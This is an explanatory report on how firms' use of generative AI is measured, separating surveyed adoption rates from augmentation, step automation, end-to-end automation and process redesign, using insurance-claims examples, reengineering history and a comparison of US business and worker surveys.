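# Adoption of Generative AI versus End-to-End Automation: How the Gap Is Measured and What It Means for Productivity

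## What it means to use AI, to automate a process and to redesign one

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or other content on request. A firm can use them lightly, as when an employee has a chatbot tidy an email, or heavily, as when an insurer's software settles claims without human review. An adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that report any use of AI, counts both the same way. It can therefore be high even when most firms have not redesigned their work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents regularly used AI of some kind. Little more than a quarter of those users had fundamentally redesigned workflows around it, and at most 12% of respondents had AI agents running at scale in any one part of the business.

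The big number and the small ones measure different depths of AI use. Depth here means how much of a firm's work AI performs, how far the firm has built it into its processes, and how little human intervention it needs. Economists and consultants disagree about how much depth matters for productivity and whether more is always better. They also use the same words for different things, which makes the disagreement harder to follow.

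### The basic terms

An AI agent is a system built on a generative model that takes a series of actions towards a goal without needing a prompt for each one. If a customer wants a refund, a chatbot can draft a reply, while an agent can look up the order, issue the refund, send the message and close the ticket. Both differ from the predictive models that businesses used earlier, which sort or score things, such as how likely an insurance claim is to be fraudulent. Papers for an August 2026 meeting of the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, record a speaker describing insurers as moving from predictive models to generative ones and then to "agentic actions". Many surveys count all three as "AI".

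A step is the smallest unit of work worth considering separately, such as reading an invoice or checking a figure. A process is an ordered series of steps that delivers a result. Davenport and Short (1990), in *The New Industrial Engineering*, defined it as "a set of logically-related tasks performed to achieve a defined business outcome" and gave paying an insurance claim as one example. They added that a process has a customer, inside or outside the firm, and that it normally crosses departments. Crossing departments causes a good deal of trouble, because often no single manager sees the whole process or has the authority to change it.

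In augmentation, a person does a step with AI help or checks the AI's output before work continues. In step automation, the AI completes the step and its output moves on without human review. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, using a data scientist as its example. If AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts a report, and she reads only the report, AI has automated the fetching and the analysis but augmented the drafting. Consecutive AI steps form an AI chain when a person checks only the last output.

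Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. Suppose a claims office of 20 people settles 1,000 claims a week, then installs an AI system and settles the same number with 16. Labour productivity rises 25%, from 50 claims per worker to 62.5. But if the system costs as much as two workers, total input falls only from the equivalent of 20 workers to 18 (ignoring desks and rent), and TFP rises by about 11%. If the system cost as much as all four workers who left, TFP would not change.

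### One claim at five depths

Suppose a homeowner's washing-machine hose bursts and soaks the kitchen floor. She reports the damage to her insurer and sends photographs and a builder's quote. The insurer has to open a file, read the documents, check that the policy covers this sort of leak, estimate the repair cost, look for signs of fraud, decide on an amount, write to her, and pay. Without AI, an adjuster (the employee who assesses claims) does most of this, and a supervisor approves the larger payments.

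The shallowest level is access to a tool. The insurer has bought chatbot licences for all its staff, but the adjuster has never opened hers. She does every step herself, and her supervisor checks the same things as before. Anyone counting licences would still class the insurer as an adopter.

Individual use comes next. The adjuster pastes the builder's quote into the chatbot, asks whether any items look overpriced, and has it draft the letter. She reads and corrects everything it produces, so all of this is augmentation. Her manager may not know she does this, and the colleague at the next desk may not do it. She has perhaps saved twenty minutes, but the claim joins the same payment queue as every other.

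AI use becomes use in a business function, here the claims department, when management picks a tool and expects everybody to work with it. An image model now estimates the damage from every set of photographs. The adjuster compares its estimate with the builder's quote, accepts or changes the number, and types it into the claims system by hand. Many American home insurers seem to have been near this level a few years ago. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reported on 194 of them for state regulators and found 54% using AI in claims. Forty-four companies used it for triage (sorting claims by urgency or difficulty) and 36 to evaluate images of the damage. Only two used it to determine the settlement amount. In both triage and image evaluation, more than 60% of the models assisted a human decision-maker. Car insurers had gone further,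 with 50 in a companion survey using models that helped set the amount. These figures are dated and mostly concern predictive models, but they show how a majority of firms can be "using AI in claims" while almost none uses it to determine what a customer gets.

When an insurer integrates AI into the process, the AI runs inside the claims system. Once the homeowner's report arrives, the software opens the file, reads the quote, compares the damage with the policy, scores the claim for fraud and proposes an amount, using the output of each step in the next. The adjuster receives the finished file and checks and approves the amount. The system then writes the letter and sends the payment. The adjuster now does very little of the work on any claim, but she still reviews every one.

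Suppliers and trade writers tend to call systems like this "automated", which can mislead. Coverager describes the drafting step of a claims-letter tool named Voltaire as automated, although the insurer reviews and approves each letter before it reaches a customer. By the definitions above, the drafting is augmented. Labelling the same tool automated rather than augmented would change a firm's answer to a survey.

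In end-to-end automation, AI carries a process from trigger to result and people handle only the exceptions. In an ordinary claim, the homeowner uploads her photographs and is paid without an adjuster's involvement. Someone steps in if the quote exceeds a set limit, the documents contradict each other, the fraud score is high, or the customer objects. Staff also review a sample of settled claims each week to check whether the system paid the right people the right sums.

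A firm can be at several of these levels at once. An insurer might automate claims for cracked phone screens end to end while its adjusters handle house fire claims without AI, so no single label would describe the whole company accurately. Most employees can report access, individual use and use in a function, because these concern people and their tools. The person answering a questionnaire may not know about integration or end-to-end automation, which are properties of a process.

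### Automating a process and redesigning it

An insurer can reach any of the five levels without changing the process. Its software could carry out the same eight steps, in the same order, that clerks followed in 1985. Process redesign, which its promoters called reengineering, means changing which steps exist, what order they come in and who is responsible for them.

The classic statement of the difference is Hammer (1990), a *Harvard Business Review* article titled *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*. Hammer argued that companies had spent heavily on information technology with disappointing results because they used it to speed up procedures that mostly dated from before computers.

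His best-known case is the department at Ford that paid suppliers. In the early 1980s it employed more than 500 people in North America, and managers thought new computer systems and tidier procedures would cut that by about 20%. Then they found that Mazda did the job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford estimated that its own department was five times as big as it should have been. Its clerks had to match 14 items of data across the purchase order, the receiving document and the supplier's invoice, and they spent most of their time on cases where the documents didn't match. Rather than give the clerks better tools for resolving mismatches, Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. A clerk on the receiving dock now checked each delivery against an online record of the order, and the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced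 the new process, headcount fell by 75%.

Mutual Benefit Life, an insurance company, redesigned how it processed policy applications but kept a person in charge of each one. An application had gone through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. This typically took 5 to 25 days, most of it spent passing information between departments. After the redesign, a single "case manager" handled each application with the help of an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules), and could consult a doctor or senior underwriter on difficult ones. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days, and case managers could handle more than twice the previous volume of applications.

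Thomas Davenport and James Short also published an article that summer, based on research in nineteen companies, with perhaps the clearest comparison of the two approaches. Portland General Electric, a utility, had asked its supplier Westinghouse to help it exchange purchase orders and similar documents by computer. Westinghouse's team estimated that this would bring efficiency gains of around 10%. The savings could be far larger if the utility also changed how it bought things and let most routine orders bypass the purchasing department. In one case, the time to execute a standard order could drop from 15 days to half a day, and the cost from almost $90 to $10.

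Automation and redesign are therefore separate choices, and a firm can make either one without the other:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Process unchanged** | Mutual Benefit Life before the change: up to 30 steps and 19 people for one application | Portland General Electric's first idea: the same purchase orders, sent by computer, for a gain of about 10% |
| **Process redesigned** | Mutual Benefit Life afterwards: one case manager sees the whole application through, with software to help | Ford's payment on receipt: no invoice, and a computer that matches the delivery to the order and prepares the cheque |

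Mutual Benefit Life's second position is debatable because its case managers relied on a good deal of software, but a person remained responsible throughout, which makes it augmentation. In the kitchen floor example, the insurer could redesign the process without AI by adopting a rule that it pays any claim under $500 on the customer's word. This would eliminate the estimate and the fraud check for those claims without automating anything.

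These cases are weak evidence of what an ordinary firm could expect, because Hammer was selling the method and chose successes, and the Westinghouse figures are projections. The two 1990 articles are also not independent. According to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, Hammer and Davenport had worked together in the 1980s with James Champy's consultancy, Index, where researchers compiled a data bank of redesign anecdotes, including the Ford story. The same article cites a series of unnamed studies from the early 1990s in which 70% or more of reengineering projects had made things worse. By the mid-1990s Hammer, Davenport and Champy had all publicly apologised, saying in essence that they had forgotten about people.

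Reengineering also had a high adoption rate. In a 1994 survey by Champy's firm, 69% of US companies had some reengineering initiative in place, according to *Business process reengineering*. That figure does not show how many had redesigned anything. In *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*, Davenport recalls several companies that claimed to be reengineering and "were really just laying off people", and he suspects some firms of doing the same today under the name of AI. He still thinks firms have the most to gain from redesigning large cross-functional processes. He says few try because most firms, particularly in the United States, have no clear idea what their processes are or who is responsible for them, and because putting a new design into practice can take many months and many millions of dollars.

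### Hard cases

The definitions look tidy on a single claim. They are less so on the systems that firms actually run.

If a customer-support bot handles two-thirds of calls and passes the rest to staff, the calls it finishes are automated end to end. It is harder to say the same of "answering customers' calls" as a whole, because a third of the volume is hard to describe as exceptions. A firm that has to answer yes or no must pick one of these views, and different managers will pick differently. The exception rate, which is the share of cases in which a person has to step in between the trigger and the result, is more useful. Here it is about 33%, which anyone can compare with last year's figure or with another company's.

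Even that number can overstate the work saved, because the calls that reach staff are probably the longer ones. Suppose 600 simple calls would take an employee 3 minutes each and 300 difficult ones 12 minutes each. If the bot takes all the simple calls, it handles two-thirds of the calls but removes only one-third of the work, or 1,800 of 5,400 minutes. A careless count would also record a success when a caller gives up on the bot and calls back the next day.

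A coding agent raises the opposite problem. An engineer gives it a bug report. It finds the faulty code, writes a fix, runs the tests and proposes a change, which she reads and approves before it goes live. This is an AI chain with a check at the end. Because she checks every change, the exception rate is 100%, the same as if she had written all the code herself. Counting human time per case as well as human interventions shows what has changed. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They treat automation as a continuum from none through partial to full, and measure how much human work time AI displaces at each level of accuracy, with people doing whatever remains. They note that engineers who study how humans work with machines have thought in such gradations since the 1970s, while economists mostly asked whether a task was automated.

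The degree of automation also depends on how closely the engineer reads the changes. If she approves forty in an hour without opening them, the review is only a formality. The process is then closer to end-to-end automation than the firm's description suggests, and surveys are unlikely to detect this.

Older software with one AI step added is a borderline case. Suppose a payment system has used fixed rules since the 1990s to compare invoices with orders and pay those that match. The firm then adds a model that reads scanned invoices, which clerks used to type in. Most invoices now go from arrival to payment with no human involvement, so the process is automated end to end. But AI does only one step, and the rules do the rest, much as Ford's computer prepared cheques without AI in the 1980s. A strict reading of "AI carries the process" would exclude this system, but a manager could honestly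 include it.

Comparing the exception rate before and after the new step helps show how much of the improvement came from AI. If typing was the last manual job left, one modest model may have cut the rate from 100% to a few per cent, and it accounts for most of the improvement. If the model replaced a scanner that already worked nearly as well, it accounts for very little. The definition of AI also affects which firms count as users. Gaffney's survey covered only "more advanced" models and excluded generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique, so an insurer that used only those to process claims would not have counted as an AI user in claims.

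### Where a process begins and ends

These distinctions depend on where a process begins and ends, which usually nobody has settled. Davenport and Short observed that the outcome of ordering goods could be the creation of the order or, more usefully, the user's receipt of the goods. A purchasing system that places every order automatically is end-to-end by the first definition but covers only the opening part of the process by the second. Ford faced a similar question about where a process begins. Its managers found that redesigning accounts payable alone was "futile", in Hammer's word, because the mismatches that kept the clerks busy began in purchasing and on the receiving dock. They had to treat all the steps in acquiring goods as one process before they could get rid of the invoice.

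Careful observers can describe the same process differently. Hammer counted up to 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people in Mutual Benefit Life's old procedure. Davenport and Short, writing about the company in the same year, counted 40 steps, 12 functional areas and more than 100 people. They may have drawn a wider boundary around the process, or one article may have followed a single application while the other covered the whole operation.

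How a firm divides its work into processes may not matter much for redesigning that work, but it matters a great deal for measuring automation. Davenport and Short thought it unimportant whether a firm treats negotiating, receiving and fulfilling an order as three processes or as one, so long as it looks at all of them. If only the receiving of orders runs without human help, however, a firm that counts three processes can report that it has automated one of them end to end, while a firm with identical operations that counts one process must report none.

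An exception rate does not remove this problem, but it makes it easier to see. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims like the one for the kitchen floor. In 50 of them, the software cannot read the documents and a person has to. In another 150, an employee has to decide whether the damage is covered or how much to pay. Another 200 need no intervention until after payment, when the customer disputes the sum or the insurer has to recover money from the maker of the hose. The exception rate is 5% if the process ends once the file is complete, 20% if it ends at payment, and 40% if it ends when the insurer closes the file for good. For a fixed set of claims, moving the end point later can raise the rate but never lower it, because every further step is another place where somebody may have to intervene. A firm could therefore make itself look much more automated by choosing an earlier end point.

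Switching off a claims system's referrals to staff would cut its exception rate to zero, even if the system paid the wrong amounts or the wrong people. The exception rate therefore means little without an error rate from a sample of claims that staff check afterwards.

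## Adoption rates and why they disagree

National statistics on AI rarely cover exception rates or error rates. Most record only whether a firm or a worker uses AI at all, and even on that question, US surveys from the same few weeks differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three of them. In the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), 18% of firms were using AI in December 2025. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce that same month.

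Sampling error explains little of the disagreement among the three surveys. The smallest had about a thousand respondents, enough to keep chance errors to a few percentage points, and the lowest and highest rates differ by sixty points.

### Who answers, and what they answer

BTOS is by far the largest of these surveys. Each year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, representing most private employers outside farming, and splits it into six panels. It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks. Answering is voluntary, and in late 2025 about 20,000 businesses responded each time, or roughly 10%.

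The Census Bureau adjusts for the missing 90% by giving more weight to the kinds of business that responded least. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists state, industry and size as the characteristics used. The top size band starts at 20 employees, so a business with 25 staff falls in the same band as one with 2,500. The adjustment also cannot help if, among similar businesses, those that use AI are more or less likely to respond.

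In late 2025 the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. Respondents could also answer that they did not know.

The Real-Time Population Survey goes to individuals. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have included questions on generative AI in it every quarter since August 2024, usually with 5,000 to 6,000 responses. They define generative AI for respondents, name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no minimum amount of use.

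The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions a standing panel of executives every month for its Survey of Business Uncertainty. The panel covers every industry except agriculture and government, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* page. In November 2025, the bank asked which of seven technologies their firms used, and 1,032 executives answered. The list included text generation with large language models (the kind of generative AI behind chatbots), robotics and autonomous vehicles. Firms using language models employed 54% of the workforce. The other 24 points of the 78% come from firms that used another technology on the list but no language model.

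Allen gives no response rate for the two smaller surveys, but a similar panel, the CFO Survey, which the Atlanta Fed helps run, may be a rough guide. In late 2025, 602 of about 2,500 financial executives, or 24%, responded to it, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*.

### How much weighting explains

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) gives every firm equal weight, so a two-person bakery counts as much as a national supermarket chain. The Survey of Business Uncertainty weights each firm by its number of employees. Because large firms use AI more, this weighting alone produces a higher adoption rate.

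The shares of firms and jobs below are real figures from Allen's note. The adoption rates are illustrative, although the two for the larger firms match those in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). One of the last two columns multiplies the adoption rate by the share of firms, and the other multiplies it by the share of jobs.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Adoption rate | Points added, by firm | Points added, by job |
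|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% | 16.15 | 4.52 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.48 | 3.10 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.33 | 20.79 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 17.6 | 30.3 |

The same answers from the same firms produce an adoption rate of about 18% or about 30%, depending on how the firms are weighted. The smallest firms account for nearly all of the weight in the 18% figure, while fewer than 1% of firms account for two-thirds of the weight in the 30% figure.

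The real figures are close to this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on a special set of BTOS questions, reports that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. That 14-point difference is a little under a quarter of the 60-point gap between BTOS and the Survey of Business Uncertainty.

No other choice of weights would close the gap in the table, because a weighted average can never exceed the highest rate that goes into it, which here is 37%. (The top class does lump together firms of 300 and 300,000 people, and the giants may use AI more, but the Census researchers' 32% already allows for that.)

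Without weighting by employment, 69.4% of firms in the Survey of Business Uncertainty used AI. The sample leans towards large firms, with 27.4% having 250 or more employees and only 38.2% having fewer than 50. But if these firms used AI at the rates in the table for their size, only about 27% of them would use it. Executives in this survey evidently report far more AI use than BTOS respondents do at firms of similar size.

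Allen thinks the most important source of disagreement is that the surveys sample and count different units, and that this "likely drives a considerable share" of the gap between the two business surveys. That seems to overstate the effect, given the numbers in his note. Most of the gap must come from what the surveyors ask, whom they ask and who agrees to answer.

Some of the firm and worker figures are also inconsistent with each other. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, then the firms where somebody uses it must employ at least 41% of workers, and probably many more, since few firms have every employee using it. The executive survey's 54% for language models is high enough, but the employment-weighted BTOS figure of 32% is not. It is even below the 35% of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week, which is a fairer comparison because BTOS asks about a two-week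 period. Government workers, whom BTOS leaves out, may account for some of the discrepancy. The rest arises because either businesses leave out some of their workers' AI use or the worker survey overstates it.

### How the wording moved the rate

From September 2023, the Bureau asked BTOS respondents whether their business had used AI "in producing goods or services", wording meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment* that the rate on this question rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then collected no data for over six weeks because of the federal government shutdown. When it resumed on 17 November 2025, it asked a broader question, whether the business had used AI in "any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%.

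The Bureau never ran the two versions side by side, so nobody can say exactly how much of the jump was real growth. It can't have been much, because the old rate had been rising by about four points a year, which would have added perhaps half a point over the weeks of the shutdown.

The jump varied a good deal by industry. Among the five large sectors that Allen examined, the proportional rise was smallest in professional services (47%, from about 23% to 33%) and largest in manufacturing (159%, from about 5% to 12%). This is probably because a law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce its service and could already have said yes to the old question, whereas a furniture factory that uses AI only to write sales brochures could say yes only to the new one. Even with the broader wording, most businesses in every sector said no. In the information sector, where use is highest,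 more than six in ten reported no AI use, according to the think tank EIG.

Large firms have more of these other functions, so the change probably affected them most. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated the employment-weighted rate at 11% using the old question, while the Census researchers estimated 32% using the new one. If both figures are right, changing a few words in the question added 21 percentage points, which is more than weighting by employment adds to the current firm rate.

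Use in production was a poor guide to how much large companies were using AI overall. The Economist's figure for use in production had recently fallen by a point, with a sharp drop at firms of more than 250 people, and the magazine concluded that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". Such use may really have dipped in 2025, but *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 30% of those large firms said they used AI when asked the new question by February 2026, and 40.7% by early October.

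The national rate has also risen. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the Census series, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. The rate rose about seven points in eleven months, roughly as much as the rewording had added at once.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this was formerly called AI. The question also has new examples, including generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. The rate was 24.2% in the first results and 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November, the newest figure in Kent Applied's November update, so the new name has caused no visible break. However, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses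 Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which adds that nobody has established a link with the renaming. The better examples might lead more businesses to say yes while the unfamiliar term discourages others from saying yes, so the two effects could be hiding each other.

### What counts as use, and who would know

Allen suspects that BTOS respondents still tend to think of substantial AI use, even after the question was reworded. For example, a plumbing business owner who asked a chatbot in the past week how to word a letter could answer yes to the current question, but many owners would answer no because the use seems too minor to report.

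In the worker survey, the adoption rate varies more than threefold depending on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Both are fair measures of how many people "use AI at work".

BTOS data also provide some direct evidence of a threshold. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms said the business itself used it. Some respondents must have known that their staff used AI but not counted this as use by the firm.

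Other respondents don't know whether their business uses AI. The Bureau's email or letter may reach somebody who doesn't know what the marketing department does. In late 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents answered "don't know". The Bureau includes them in the total when it calculates percentages, which lowers the reported rate. If all their businesses had been using AI, the rate would have been about 29% instead of 18%. That is the most the "don't know" answers could have changed the rate, but it doesn't account for respondents who wrongly answered no.

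Employees who use AI without telling their employer would cause wrong answers of that sort, and surveys in 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of such use. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement, because executives now report such high rates themselves. That is reasonable for the executive survey but less convincing for BTOS, whose respondents report low rates. Hidden use is one way to explain how 41% of workers could be using generative AI when firms with only 32% of the jobs say they use any AI.

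Payment records don't depend on what a survey respondent knows. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. But Ramp's customers are unlikely to be representative of American businesses. Payment also shows only that a firm has access to AI, so these records would count the insurer whose adjuster has never opened her chatbot. They would also miss a firm whose staff all use free accounts.

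Executives should know more than most BTOS respondents about what their firms do with AI, but they may be under more pressure to say they use it. Allen points out that this pressure has probably reversed since ChatGPT was new, when companies worried about leaks of confidential data and admitting to using AI could be awkward. Now a senior manager may feel that a firm without AI looks badly run.

The list of seven technologies probably contributes to the high rates executives report, since it reminds them of things they would not otherwise have thought of as AI, but executives also report high rates without it. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas simply asked 313 Texas executives whether their firms were currently using AI, and two-thirds said yes (*Special Questions*, 2026). BTOS stood at about 20% at the time.

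It is hard to tell how much of this is exaggeration. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that about nine in ten executives in the four-country survey that includes the Atlanta Fed's questions said AI had so far had no effect on their firm's productivity. Executives who wanted to impress would be unlikely to say that. But it is easier to exaggerate AI use than a productivity gain, because somebody might ask for proof of the gain. The executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may also run better-organised firms than average, and those firms may use more AI. Asking the same executives both the BTOS question and the question that lists seven technologies would help separate these explanations.

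### Workers who use AI in organisations that have not adopted it

A survey of public-sector workers comes closer to that kind of test, because the same people reported both their own use and their employer's. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, November 2026) covers 3,362 workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries, who answered in March 2025. In the EU, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had formally adopted AI. The gap was smaller elsewhere, at 70% against 32% in the US, 55% against 36% in the UK, and 84% against just over half in South Africa.

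The same people gave both answers, so different samples cannot explain the gap. However, the EU's 65% figure covers only generative AI, while its 19% figure covers AI of any kind. The share of EU respondents who had used any AI was 74%, so the like-for-like gap is even wider. But these figures seem to include people who had tried AI and stopped using it. Across all the countries, 74% had used some form of AI at work and 63% still did.

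The 65% may be too high. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paid about £1.20 for seven minutes. The questionnaire was in English in every country. Only 568 respondents were in the EU, more than three-quarters of them aged 40 or under, and the researchers did not reweight the answers to match the public workforce. Polish or Portuguese civil servants who fill in English questionnaires online for money are probably more comfortable with new software than their colleagues. Paid panels have this weakness whenever the subject is technology, and this survey's attention check doesn't correct it.

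The 19% may be too low. About three-quarters of the EU respondents did not supervise anyone, and an ordinary teacher or nurse might not know what the ministry has bought. Even so, only very large errors in both figures would close the 46-point gap. The gap was widest in education, where 86% of EU respondents used AI and 22% said their organisation had adopted it. A head teacher could truthfully say that the school had not adopted AI while most of its staff were using it to write emails and reports.

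### What each rate can answer

BTOS is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen concludes. It is safest to read its figure as the share that consider their use worth reporting, and to compare only figures collected with the same wording. The Real-Time Population Survey is the better guide to how many people use generative AI in their jobs. Allen sensibly treats the 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty as an upper bound on the share of people who have access to AI tools at work, because all 5,000 employees of a company are counted even if only three of them use a chatbot.

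None of these rates measures depth, meaning how much of the work AI does. The insurer can give both business surveys the same answers whether its adjuster pastes quotes into a chatbot or its software settles claims without her. Asking how often people use AI helps only a little, because it measures the time a person spends with a tool, and end-to-end automation removes the person. If the insurer automated its claims and moved its adjusters to work that involves no AI, the share of workers using AI would fall, even though AI would be doing far more of the firm's work.

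## Asking firms how deeply they use AI

Some surveys ask how deeply a firm uses AI as well as whether it uses it at all. They count the departments and tasks in which the firm uses AI, ask whether AI helps employees or replaces them, or ask how far the firm has reorganised around it. These questions measure different aspects of depth, so a firm can score high on one and low on another.

### Functions and tasks

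The largest survey of this kind is a supplement to the Census Bureau's BTOS. The supplement ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses their responses.

The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) lists 15 business functions and asks whether the business used AI in each during the last six months. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

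A count of the functions in which a firm uses AI measures the breadth of use inside the firm, not its depth. A ten-person company whose owner asks a chatbot about an advert, a tax form and a job description has used AI in three functions, while an insurer whose software settles claims without an adjuster may have used it in only one. Small firms also have fewer functions, and a single experiment within the six-month window counts as use.

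In McKinsey's 2026 survey, by Tinkoff and colleagues, 56% of respondents said their organisations used AI in three or more functions, up from 51% a year earlier. This need not contradict the Census result for three or fewer functions, because firms using AI in exactly three belong to both groups and McKinsey's respondents work for much larger organisations.

The Census Bureau also asked which kinds of work employees used generative AI for. Among firms where employees used it, 65% named three kinds or fewer. The most common was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). These categories are so broad that a firm where one person used AI to edit one email ticks the same box as a firm that drafts all its contracts with AI. The questionnaire also has no question about how many employees do either.

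A survey of workers can supply that missing number. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026 with nearly 14,000 employed respondents. The researchers looked up the ten most important tasks for each respondent's occupation in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, then the ones they regularly used generative AI for. Their answers give an adoption rate for each task among the people who do it.

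They call the pattern "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had rates above 70%. Among tasks, two in five had adoption rates above 20%, and none had rates above 70%. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it.

The study measures depth by how many people use AI for a task, not by how much of the task the AI does or whether anybody checks it. Letter-writing would look shallow if 40% of adjusters let AI write whole letters and sent them unread, but deep if 90% used it only to fix their commas.

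The same data offer evidence on whether shallow use comes before deeper use. Experienced users turn to AI for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs include a task where AI is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-off effort to learn the tool on an obvious use and then apply it elsewhere. If so, use should keep deepening. Another possible explanation is that people who like new software start earlier and use it for more things. And learning by individuals need not lead to automation by firms, since an adjuster who goes from two AI-assisted tasks to six is still checking everything herself.

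### Help, replacement and job cuts

The supplement's most useful question on depth is what AI did to employees' tasks. Firms could answer that AI performed a task an employee used to do, supplemented or enhanced an employee's task, or introduced a new one, and they could choose more than one answer. Among firms using AI, 91% said it supplemented or enhanced employees' tasks, and 66% chose only that answer. Of the firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, 71% said the number of tasks was small.

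These figures imply that fewer than 2% of all firms have used AI to replace more than a small number of tasks. If 66% of AI-using firms only augment, at most 34% replaced any task. Of those that did, 29% replaced more than a small number. That makes at most 10% of AI-using firms, and 18% of all firms use AI.

That is a low ceiling, but the question is imprecise. It doesn't specify whether a person still reviews the output. The insurer whose image model estimates the damage could say that AI now performs a task its adjuster used to do, even though she checks every estimate. Under this report's definitions that is augmentation, so the answers could overstate step automation. They could also understate it, because a firm that opened last year with AI doing its bookkeeping never had an employee doing that task and can't report having replaced one. The question also doesn't define "a small number",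 so one task that filled forty people's days would count as small.

Job cuts are rarer still, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI-related employment decreases in 2% of firms. The Bureau asked only firms using AI about this, so the 2% is probably a share of users, which would make it well under 1% of all businesses. The figure covers six months and leaves out jobs that a firm would have filled without AI but never advertised.

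McKinsey's figure is much higher. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 14% of respondents at AI-using organisations said AI had contributed to a fall in total headcount over the past year. The longer period explains some of the difference, and so does firm size. McKinsey counted only falls of 3% or more. A five-person firm can reach that threshold only by losing at least a fifth of its staff, while a company with 20,000 employees can reach it by not replacing people who leave. McKinsey's respondents also overestimated how common declines would be. In 2025, 32% expected one over the following year, compared with the 14% who now report one, and 39% expect one over the coming year.

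### What the Census regressions show

The supplement also asked what firms had changed in order to use AI. The options included training staff, hiring people with AI skills, buying equipment or cloud storage, changing how the firm manages data, and bringing in consultants. One option, "Developed new workflows", comes close to process redesign, but the form doesn't distinguish small changes, such as having staff paste their meeting notes into a chatbot, from large ones, such as removing half the steps in a claims process.

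The Census researchers then used regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with another while holding other measured things fixed. Firms that used AI in more functions, used it for more worker tasks, or made more operational investment in it tended to report better commercial performance.

Employment followed a different pattern. Firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in operational changes, were more likely to report that employment had fallen. Once the researchers controlled for functions and investment, using AI for more worker tasks had no significant link to falling employment. This fits the idea that giving employees a chatbot changes how they work, but that a firm has to build AI into the business before the number of employees it needs changes.

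The regressions show associations, which don't establish that deeper AI use makes firms more productive and smaller. A firm that is doing well has the money and management time to try AI in another department, so success may come before deeper AI use. Good management may also lead firms both to do well and to adopt new tools quickly. And because one person answers every question, including one that rates the business from "excellent" to "poor", an optimistic owner may overstate both the firm's performance and its use of AI.

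The employment result may reflect companies that had already decided to cut costs and brought in AI to cover for the people they were losing. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI caused a change in headcount. Only about 400 firms, or 2% of the roughly 21,000 AI-using respondents, reported a decrease.

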